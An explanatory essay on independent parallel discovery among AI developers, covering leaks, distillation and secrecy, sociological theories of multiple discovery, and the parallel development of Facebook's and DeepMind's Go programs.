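# Independent parallel discovery of key techniques among AI developers

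## What counts as an independent discovery

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched o1, a model of the same kind from the American company OpenAI. Just over an hour later, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K1.5 and made much the same claim, according to *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1* (Zheng, 2025).

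Near-coincidences like this one are common among AI developers and have two broad explanations. Information may leak from whoever is ahead, allowing rivals to follow close behind. Or rivals may find the same things anyway, because they work on the same problems with the same public science and similar machines. Both explanations fit the short gaps between discoveries in recent years. The difference would show only if developers kept their secrets, because rivals who had relied on leaks would then fall further behind.

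R1 and K1.5 show how hard it is to tell whether a discovery was independent. Moonshot could have rushed out an announcement in an hour, but it could not have trained a model in that time, and Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* lists earlier models in the same series from as early as November 2024. But both companies released their models after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, and *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits o1 with pioneering it. So the two Chinese models look independent of each other, but not of OpenAI.

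What counts as an independent discovery matters because some forecasts of advanced AI have a single project gaining a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower any opponent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this depends on the size of the lead. Very advanced AI might give such an advantage over a competitor stuck with today's systems, but not over one only slightly behind. Whether anyone can get far enough ahead depends partly on why leads have been short so far. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* plays down the "secret sauce" of AI companies because models anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) allows for the possibility that a frontier company keeps its innovations from the rest of the industry and the followers slow down substantially.

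### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A developer trains the network by repeatedly giving it examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. Running the trained network doesn't require understanding its weights, so someone who steals a copy of them has a working model.

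A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Companies bill by the token. According to Zheng's figures, in January 2025 DeepSeek charged about $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

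Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model practices predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, and so learns grammar, facts and many general skills. Fine-tuning trains the model further to imitate a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating examples, and training makes the attempts that score highly more likely. According to the news site The Decoder, Kimi K1.5 went through all three stages in this order.

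R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental forerunner to R1, is a clear example of reinforcement learning because its developers skipped supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program rewarded the ones that were correct and in the right format. Each answer was then scored relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones.

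Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. On one benchmark, the 2024 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

### Five routes to a second arrival

A second developer can reach the same result without any contact with the first. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, six weeks into a job at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes, which are very hard to recover from the product. GCHQ shared the method with its intelligence allies but did not publish it. A few years later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found and published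 the same method, now known by their initials as RSA. Cocks learned of this from a copy of *Scientific American*, as he recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. His colleague Malcolm Williamson secretly found the key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman made famous, and Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

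Even so, everyone in that story could draw on the same number theory. Most pairs of discoveries follow some earlier public work, and when both build directly on it, that work is their common ancestor. One common ancestor of R1 and K1.5 is chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique for getting a language model to write out intermediate steps. The difference between having a common ancestor and having no contact is a matter of degree, and it depends on how close the public work had already come to the discovery. If only a short step remained, it is not very surprising that several groups took it around the same time.

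Another route starts from an existence signal, the bare news that something works. At the end of 2020, the AI company DeepMind won a blind test of protein-structure prediction by a wide margin with a system called AlphaFold2. Its researchers outlined the design in a conference talk but had not yet published the method. A group at the University of Washington set out to achieve similar results without it. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five features the group took from the talk and describes trying many ways to combine them. The group's first version beat every entrant in the test except AlphaFold2. A later one, RoseTTAFold, came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy. The group's paper appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's.

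That group had an outline as well as the bare news. People have long disagreed about how much an outline helps. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin on this disagreement among American officials in the late 1940s. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, guarded the most technical secrets, while his opponents thought a rival would save time just by knowing the general outline.

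The Soviet atomic bomb is the standard example of a second developer succeeding after a leak. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on detailed descriptions of the American plutonium weapon, and Soviet scientists built theirs largely to the same design and tested it in August 1949. AI companies have had leaks as well. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of system designs, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets. Such incidents establish that information got out, but they explain a rival's later success only if evidence connects that information to the rival's product.

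Ideas can leak without being stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, points out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are also the most compact. It gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

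Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes how a copier sends many carefully chosen queries to a rival's model, saves the answers and trains on them. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built R1 partly in this way. (DeepSeek has also openly distilled R1 into smaller models of its own.) Distillation transfers capability more than technique, because the copier gets a model that behaves like the original but may learn little about how its makers trained it.

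Real cases mix these routes. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that distillation helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors are at least as important to how fast they follow. She named genuine innovation by Chinese engineers and the leaking of secrets through cyber intrusion and insiders.

Whether two developers have made the same discovery depends on how loosely it is described. An employee at a leading Chinese AI firm told Zheng that R1 and K1.5 broadly follow o1's direction but may not use identical technical solutions. The three models embody one discovery if it is described as reinforcement learning that gets a language model to reason at length, but they may embody three if it is described as a full training recipe. Looser descriptions therefore raise the count of what the sociologist Robert Merton called multiples,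 which are discoveries that two or more people or groups make without getting them from each other, as opposed to singletons, which only one person or group makes.

### Leads and the dates that measure them

A lead is the time between one developer having a capability and the next developer matching it. Its length depends on which dates you compare. The internal date is the day a developer first had the technique or model working in-house, and the release date is the day the public first saw it. Cocks's method has an internal date of 1973 and a release date of 1997, so GCHQ was a few years ahead of MIT by internal date and about two decades behind by release date.

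For most AI cases, only release dates are available, and these can mislead in either direction. A developer may hold back a result for months, which hides a real lead, or may rush out a half-finished version because a rival has just announced. Two announcements on the same day are therefore weak evidence of when the work was done. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had refuted a well-known conjecture in computer science, but *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core discovery to ten days earlier.

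A developer can also lead because it has more chips, even if its rivals know all the same techniques. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 and found that higher training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, explains 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, contains an equation that separates a follower's own work from what it gets from the leader. Write $F$ for the leader's level of capability and $F_B$ for the follower's. The follower then advances at the rate

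$$\dot{F}_B(t) = a_B\, e^{\gamma_B t}\, \frac{\phi(F_B(t))}{\phi(0)} + \delta\, \max(F(t) - F_B(t),\, 0).$$

The part before the plus sign describes the follower's own research, which starts at a pace $a_B$, grows over time at the rate $\gamma_B$, and is multiplied by $\phi$, a factor that depends on how good the follower's AI already is. The part after the plus sign describes diffusion, the transfer of knowledge from the leader, which is proportional to the gap.

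Suppose, for illustration, that both sides do their own research at the same pace. The gap then shrinks as $e^{-\delta t}$, so with $\delta = 0.7$ per year it halves about every year. With $\delta = 0$ it never closes, and it may even widen if better AI speeds up research, because the leader has the better AI. Whether leads would stay small without leaks therefore depends on how much of the catching-up comes from $\delta$ and how much from the follower's own research. This is hard to work out because $\delta$ combines papers, gossip, stolen files, distillation and seeing a rival's product, and secrecy does not stop all of these at once.

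### Three levels of secrecy

If every developer published its findings immediately, all would work from the same knowledge, and none could lead by knowing more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the ideal form of open source and notes that real releases fall short because they are delayed and some research stays private.

Secrecy can tighten through three levels. At the first, private leaks stop, so nobody steals a method, talks about it carelessly, or takes it to a competitor when changing jobs. Developers still publish papers and sell products. At the second level, they also stop publishing technical work, and rivals see only the products. At the third, rivals do not learn that the capability exists.

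| Route | Level 1: no private leaks | Level 2: no publication either | Level 3: existence hidden too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | open | open | open |
| Common ancestor | open | open, but only from work already public | open, but only from work already public |
| Existence signal | open | open | closed |
| Leak | closed | closed | closed |
| Distillation | open while the leader sells access | open while the leader sells access | closed |

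How much the second level protects depends on the technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish insights by how well outsiders can observe them. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product, so ending publication would hide it almost completely. Their example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer is the idea of a reasoning model, which learns through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before it answers.

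The third level is expensive for a company because it cannot sell a capability whose existence it must keep secret. Governments have managed it, as GCHQ did when it hid its method from the public for 24 years. The MIT group found the method anyway, but this is only one case, and a talented newcomer at GCHQ had solved the problem overnight.

Silence can also be informative. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that American, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they had secret programs and wrote to Stalin in April to urge work on a uranium bomb. The silence was a sign that others thought a bomb was worth pursuing. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed that one worked, and the Soviet leadership responded by setting up a special committee to build its own as soon as possible.

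## Theories of multiple discovery and their critics

Sociologists were collecting cases of multiple discovery long before groups at GCHQ and MIT invented the same cipher. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They drew on histories of science and technology, and their list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), the telephone (Bell and Gray), the trolley car, and the telescope, which has nine claimants.

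Ogburn used the list to argue that inventions depend heavily on the state of a culture, not only on the ability of its inventors. He granted that inventors are abler than most people, but the spread of ability in a population may stay the same for a long time while the stock of things to invent with keeps growing. Once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat. He was less confident about the wheel, which people may have invented only once. He also thought a list of one-time inventions would prove little, because nobody has reason to invent a thing again once it is widely known.

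### Merton's argument from forestalled work

Robert Merton gathered 264 cases and in 1961 turned Ogburn's last point into a general claim. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton held that multiple discoveries are the rule and single discoveries need explaining, because a single discovery is only a multiple that someone forestalled. A scientist who reads of a rival's success may drop the project and never mention it. The record then shows one discoverer, although the second scientist would have made the same discovery if the news had arrived a few months later.

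Merton's evidence for this was largely how scientists behave. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes them hiding their early work and publishing too soon for fear of being beaten. They would have little reason to do either if they thought nobody else could find the same thing.

Merton was more careful about inevitability than his reputation suggests. Lists of multiples omit everyone who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. Merton warned that if a funder cuts "wasteful duplication" down to a single grant, the discovery may stop being inevitable. He also thought genius mattered. Other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken many people to do so. On that view, competitors can close a lead that rests on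 one brilliant researcher, though perhaps only with a much larger team.

The forestalling argument is hard to test because it can fit almost any evidence, counting discoveries with two finders as support and those with one as forestalled. A fairer test is how often scientists are beaten to a discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reports a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in which 63% said they had been beaten at least once, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk was about 2.5% per project.

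In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%. The rate in the field's records was about 3%. Scientists who behave as though a rival is always close behind may therefore be wrong, and Merton's inference from their behavior holds only if they are roughly right.

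### Multiples by luck

The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way for multiples to arise by chance. A thousand apples hang on a tree, and a thousand blindfolded people each reach up and take hold of one. There is one hand per apple on average, but some apples get several hands and others get none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (1978) applied the same mathematics, the Poisson distribution, to the lists of multiples. If findable ideas have $\mu$ discoverers each on average, the share of ideas with exactly $k$ discoverers is

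$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

With $\mu = 1$, 37% of the ideas have no discoverer, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. The historical record includes only the 63% that somebody finds, and 42% of those are multiples. Multiples can therefore be common even though more than a third of the ideas go unfound and no particular discovery is inevitable.

The model assumes that attempts are independent, so one person's success doesn't change anyone else's chances. But people who had the same teachers may all work in the same area, which produces more multiples and leaves more discoveries unmade. People who hear that a discovery has been made will turn to another, which produces fewer multiples. The model also treats every discovery as equally easy to make.

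It fits Merton's 264 cases well at the low end and badly at the high end:

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson model, $\mu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

No single value of $\mu$ fits Merton's counts. Under the model, the ratio of triples to doubles should be $\mu/3$, the ratio of quadruples to triples $\mu/4$, and so on, so each pair of neighboring rows gives an estimate of $\mu$. The doubles and triples imply 0.85, the triples and quadruples 1.3, and the next pair 1.8. The six cases with five discoverers and the eight with exactly six imply 8. Some ideas therefore attract far more discoverers than chance alone would produce.

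### News that stops a rival

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner (1983) attacked the assumption of independence. They argued that people who hear of a first discovery stop before they complete their own, so the number of multiples depends on how fast news travels as well as on how ripe the idea was for discovery.

Secrecy could therefore raise the number of duplicate discoveries. If a rival is already working on a problem and has an even chance of solving it in any given year, the chance that it makes the same discovery before hearing of the first is about 6% when the news takes a month to arrive and 75% when it takes two years. Only the delay explains this difference, because the rival's ability and the ripeness of the idea are the same in both cases.

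Patent data provide some evidence that earlier disclosure reduces duplicate invention. Before 2000, the US patent office kept applications private until it granted them, which could take years. That year it began disclosing most of them after 18 months. Clancy reports that Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change and found that earlier disclosure cut the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5–15%. Most of the overlap continued even when inventors could have looked up the earlier application.

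Researchers do not always stop when a rival publishes first. Hill and Stein studied teams that had run their experiments on a protein but had not yet submitted its structure when a rival published one. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already submitted when a rival published. They also wrote more about what the protein does and more often used the rival's structure to help work out their own. Their results still appeared, but were no longer independent of the rival's.

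Long secrecy also counteracts the first effect, because it removes the shared material that leads people to work on the same problems. Clancy describes research on the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Year by year, the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike. Something similar happened to mathematics during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the country who might know the answer before he could ask a Soviet colleague, whose countrymen had worked on such problems at length.

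If researchers suddenly stop sharing results, those already close to a discovery should duplicate each other's work more often. If they don't share results for decades, they may no longer be looking for the same things.

### The long tail in citation data

Merton's list is small, and he chose the cases one by one. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to find multiples automatically in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. Their tool is the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. Among later papers, let $N_i$ be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. Then

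$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}.$$

If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 10 cite both and 30 cite only the older references, $D$ is 0.5. Li and colleagues argue that a high $D$ means a paper has displaced its most-cited reference on the same problem, as the light bulb displaced the candle. To check this, they compared the field of each paper in the top 2% by $D$ with that of its most-cited reference. The two shared a field 62% of the time, against 1.5% for random pairs.

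They then selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and counted papers that had displaced the same reference as one multiple discovery. This gave 624 multiples from 1900 to 2020. For comparison, they used Merton's 264 cases, 1,434 that Simonton had collected over a decade, and 880 from a database of protein structures. In all four datasets, cases with many discoverers were much more common than the Poisson model predicts. A power law, in which the frequency of cases falls more slowly as the number of discoverers rises, described the data better.

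Li and colleagues nonetheless side with Merton. They reject the mathematics but keep the claim that discoveries arise from their historical setting rather than from isolated genius. They argue that if Watson and Crick had not described the double helix in 1953, Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's paper of the same year would have advanced biology.

A long tail fits that claim, but it fits others too. Suppose all attempts are independent, and 90% of ideas average 0.5 discoverers each while the other 10% average 5.5. The overall mean is still 1, but 4.7% of ideas have six or more discoverers, compared with 0.06% when all ideas are equally attractive. That would support Merton, at least for the popular ideas. But discoverers who copied one another or gave one another hints would also produce a long tail, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

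Shared citations cannot establish that two discoveries were independent. Two papers that displace the same reference built on the same earlier work, but their authors may also have exchanged ideas along the way. The citation method treats the two double helix papers as parallel discoveries, even though one of them benefited from a leak. Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory, and he and Crick had read a report containing her measurements, all without her knowledge. Kang and Bekkers (2022) raise the same question about patents, where parallel inventions may come from inventors exchanging ideas.

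The disruption index also has trouble with simultaneous breakthroughs, which it is supposed to find. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the citing paper's score can fall from 1, the maximum, to −1, the minimum. Later authors tend to cite the pair together, so the index treats the cited paper as older work that the citing paper failed to replace. The ten papers where the index disagreed most with their own measure all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, some by rivals and some by authors who had split one result across two papers. A search that keeps only high scores will therefore tend to miss simultaneous papers that cite each other.

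### Protein structures with dated deposits

Better evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers try to determine the three-dimensional shape of a known molecule, usually a protein. Journals require authors to deposit the finished structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive records the deposit date but hides the structure from everyone else, including the journal's reviewers, until its release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein used these records to find races in which each team deposited its structure before it could have seen the other's.

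In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of a pair of linked proteins on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited the same structure a week later. The archive released Irvine's in June and Leiden's in August. While the Leiden team's paper was under review, the team read Irvine's paper and found the proteins' arrangement "essentially identical" to their own. Leiden had collected its experimental data seven months before Irvine did. As with GCHQ and MIT, the choice of date determines which team was ahead.

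Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 structures in the sample, or about 5%. These cases are much harder to explain by leaks than anything on the older lists, because the archive kept the finished work hidden. Scientists could still hear at a conference which protein a rival was studying, but that would not tell them the positions of its atoms, and crystallographers are secretive.

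The 5% also leaves out everyone who gave up or changed course before depositing, as well as near-ties, because Hill and Stein dropped races with less than two weeks between the releases. Merton could fairly say that most forestalled work is missing from it. Other factors raise the figure. Proteins count as the same at 50% similarity, and duplicates are unusually likely in this field because each question has one right answer and 91% of proteins are solved with the same method.

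### Critics of the matching

All these counts depend on someone judging that two discoveries are the same. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, challenged such judgments in a 1959 essay on the conservation of energy, a standard example of a multiple. Ogburn and Thomas list five discoverers for it in the 1840s, and Kuhn examined twelve from the two decades after 1830. Some, like James Joule, measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces, and some were thinking about the efficiency of engines. Others, like Michael Faraday, held that the forces of nature turn into one another, but did not state a quantity that stays constant. Kuhn concluded that no two of them had said the same thing. Physicists soon afterwards built the law from parts these men had supplied, and later readers saw it in every paper because they already knew it.

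This objection is serious where the idea was still vague when people had it. It is much weaker for a protein structure or a theorem, which can be compared line by line. Merton could also answer that Joule and Julius Robert Mayer fought over priority, which would be strange if each thought the other had found something else. Kuhn himself attributed the timing to things the twelve people he studied had in common, including new experiments on converting one force into another and a widespread interest in engines. He disputed that they had all made a single discovery, but he accepted that common influences led to their work.

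The economist Jacob Schmookler, who studied patents, complained in 1966 that people who compile lists of multiple inventions match them too loosely, since a word like "typewriter" or "reaper" covers many different machines. Ogburn and Thomas's list supports his complaint. Its entry for the flying machine puts the Wright brothers beside Samuel Langley, whose listed dates are for models that flew without a pilot. Its entry for the principle of hydrostatics pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later. Ogburn and Thomas knew about the problem. They marked doubtful names with question marks and left out the circulation of the blood because William Harvey had contributed so much more than his predecessor Andrea Cesalpino.

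Modern methods face the same difficulty. Michaël Bikard identifies "paper twins" by looking for papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, and he concedes in INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more identical than others. Where the standard is strict, the numbers drop sharply. Until 2013 the US patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed substantively the same invention. Clancy compares 1,329 decisions in such proceedings with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02%. (Inventors who searched the records and steered clear of an existing patent never enter that count.)

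Merton's best reply to Schmookler would be that different machines can do the same job. If the Wrights had failed, someone else would have flown an airplane, and it would not have mattered much if its wings were different. This reply works well for estimating how long a lead will last, because a rival with a different design still has the capability. But it doesn't help much in judging from a resemblance between two designs where the rival got the idea.

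Don Patinkin, another economist, proposed a stricter test in 1983, under which a discovery should count only if it was the author's central message. A reader can recognize that message by its place in the work and how often the author returns to it. Patinkin applied the test to John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*, whose central idea is that changes in output bring saving and investment into balance. Admirers of the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and of a group in Stockholm had credited them with the same discovery. Patinkin found related passages in their work but thought their central messages were different, so he did not count the case as a multiple.

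Merton had already anticipated part of Patinkin's objection. He distinguished between a person having an idea and a science absorbing it, and he noted that published findings often go unnoticed until someone makes them again. He could also reply that even a passing remark proves the idea was within reach. Still, Patinkin's test would remove many entries from the lists of multiple discoveries. The test also matters for rival AI companies, because a developer that mentions a technique once in an appendix and moves on does not have the capability in any useful sense. It could, however, catch up very quickly after seeing a competitor succeed.

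Critics also object that people who compile lists of multiples work from memory, and people remember famous cases. As Clancy points out, lists like Ogburn and Thomas's show that multiples are possible but not how common they are, because the lists weren't drawn from a full population of ideas. Studies that start from a full population mostly find rates of a few percent or less. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is a constant 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will have published it after 20 years. These figures fit poorly with Merton's claim that singletons are the exception.

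But the famous cases may differ from other discoveries in ways besides fame. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on protein structures that were the subject of races received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on other structures. Clancy cites a companion study by Hill and Stein in which the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the typical group. If an important idea has a 10% chance each year of being discovered by someone else, the chance that no one else has discovered it after 20 years is 12%. Merton's theory looks wrong about the average paper, but it may well be right about discoveries that people can anticipate.

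### A handful of companies

There are few frontier AI developers, and they resemble one another. Their researchers come from the same university departments, use much of the same software and compete on the same benchmarks. If five companies each have an independent 20% chance of finding a given technique in some period, the average number of discoverers is 1, as with the apples. In that case, 67% of the techniques would be found by at least one company, and 39% of those would be multiples.

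If the companies instead think alike, each might have a 40% chance of finding any technique in the same half of the set and no chance of finding the others. The average is still one discovery per technique, but multiples make up 72% of the techniques found, and the industry misses 54% of the techniques it could have found instead of 33%. Frequent duplicates among such companies would therefore be evidence of similar habits as much as of inevitable discoveries.

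The small number of companies also weakens Merton's argument that a discovery becomes likely when enough people work on the problem separately. A company may employ hundreds of researchers, but if its managers back one approach, they amount to only a few separate attempts. If there are only five companies and all of them drop the same unpromising line of work, nobody is left to pursue it.

The theory predicts the most duplication for techniques whose value is obvious beforehand, such as those that promise a higher score on a benchmark everyone reports. Secrecy should do little to prevent this duplication and might even increase it. The theory predicts the least duplication for techniques that seem important only in hindsight. If one company finds such a technique and keeps quiet, its rivals have no reason to look for it.

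## Facebook's and DeepMind's Go programs, 2014–2016

In 2014 Go offered good conditions for duplicate discovery. Researchers agreed on the goal, which was to beat professional players. They could train their programs on large collections of expert games and test them against the same free programs, such as GNU Go and Pachi. Two groups published the same technique that December. By the end of 2015 Facebook and Google's DeepMind had both used it to build much stronger programs, though DeepMind's was far better than Facebook's.

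### Why Go was hard for search programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Traditional game programs look ahead by trying each move, each reply and so on. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a chess game lasts about 80 turns with about 35 legal moves per turn, and a Go game about 150 turns with about 250 legal moves per turn. That makes roughly $10^{123}$ possible sequences of moves in chess and $10^{360}$ in Go.

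Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, partly by counting pieces. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that hand-written rules for making this estimate failed in Go because influence, territory and the safety of a group depend on the wider position. The best Go programs instead used Monte Carlo tree search. From a given position, the program plays out many quick, partly random games, called rollouts, and counts the wins that follow each move. It then runs more rollouts on the moves that lead to wins more often. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level.

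Expert players consider only a few of the 250 moves available each turn, and a neural network can learn from their games which ones. The network receives the board as a small image, with separate layers for each player's stones and for details such as how close a group is to capture. It outputs a probability for each of the 361 points, and training raises the probability of the move the expert chose. A search program can then skip the unlikely moves. Considering ten moves per turn instead of 250 reduces the number of four-move sequences to examine from about 4 billion to 10,000.

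### Two move predictors in December 2014

*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) describes an eight-layer network trained at the University of Edinburgh on a single graphics processor (GPU) for about four days. It predicted the expert's move 41.1% of the time in professional games and 44.4% in games from KGS, an internet Go server. The same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55% on KGS games. Their group, which included researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain, used a twelve-layer network and 50 GPUs. Without search, their network won 97% of its games against GNU Go, and Clark and Storkey's won between 85% and 91%.

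Maddison and colleagues say that they learned of the Edinburgh work only after doing their own, and that Clark and Storkey had reached a similar approach independently. Differences between the designs support this account. The DeepMind group gave its network data on how recently each stone had been played. Clark and Storkey deliberately left out previous moves because they feared that the network would learn to play near the last stone instead of basing its moves on the board position. That choice probably explains part of the difference in accuracy. Both groups also tried building the board's symmetry into their networks. This helped at Edinburgh, but the DeepMind group found that the benefit disappeared in larger networks.

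Both networks nevertheless built on work from 2008, when Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a much shallower network to predict expert moves with 34–37% accuracy. Both groups cite that work, and Sutskever also co-wrote the DeepMind paper. Deep networks had since transformed image recognition, so trying a deeper one on Go was a fairly small step.

Anyone who read the two papers could see that the thing to try in 2015 was combining such a network with tree search. Clark and Storkey called this the "most obvious" next step and suggested reinforcement learning as another improvement. Maddison and colleagues had already tried the combination, and it beat their network alone in 87% of games.

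### DarkForest

Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu at Facebook began developing their program, DarkForest, in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). They built openly on DeepMind's 2014 paper, using the same public collection of KGS games and a similar way of feeding each player's strength into the network.

The main addition in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) was to train the network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Tian and Zhu hoped this would make it concentrate on a plan and give it more to learn from each position. It predicted the next move only about two percentage points more accurately than the DeepMind network. But networks trained to predict two or three moves had win rates against Pachi 10 to 15 percentage points higher than a network trained to predict one.

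Amateur Go ranks rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have their own dan ranks above that. On KGS, the best DarkForest network reached 3 dan without any search. It was strong in whole-board play but sometimes lost a group of stones in close fighting, where a single mistake can be decisive. Tian and Zhu therefore added a tree search that considered only the network's top three to five moves. The combined program reached 5 dan, using 44 GPUs and 13 seconds per move. In January 2016, a version with 64 GPUs came third in a KGS tournament for programs. Tian and Zhu say it would have won if not for a bug in its time management.

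### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo also begins with a network that predicts expert moves, which its developers call the policy network. They trained it for about three weeks on 50 GPUs, and the best version predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then made a copy and improved it by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day of this training, it beat the original in more than 80% of games.

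The biggest addition was a second network, the value network, which predicts the winner from a given position. The first attempt to train it on human games failed. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorized games instead of learning to judge positions. Silver and colleagues solved this by generating more than 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each. Training on these positions took another week.

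AlphaGo's search uses both networks. At each position $s$ in the tree, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the move so far, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has already tried nine times gets a bonus proportional to 0.04. An untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus proportional to 0.1, so the search soon tries it. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's prediction with the result of one rollout.

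In this search, the policy network trained only on human games worked better than the copy improved by self-play, probably because people consider a wider range of good moves. Self-play therefore contributed mainly to the value network.

On 5–9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, and won all five formal games and three of five faster, informal ones. It was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a head start. This version ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

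### The same idea at very different strengths

| Part | DarkForest | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Move-predicting network | 12 layers, about 57% accurate | 13 layers, 55–57% accurate |
| Tree search with rollouts | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning from self-play | no | yes |
| Value network | no | yes |
| Training | 4 GPUs, about two weeks | 50 GPUs, about a month |
| GPUs in play | 44–64 | 8 on one machine, 176 against Fan Hui |
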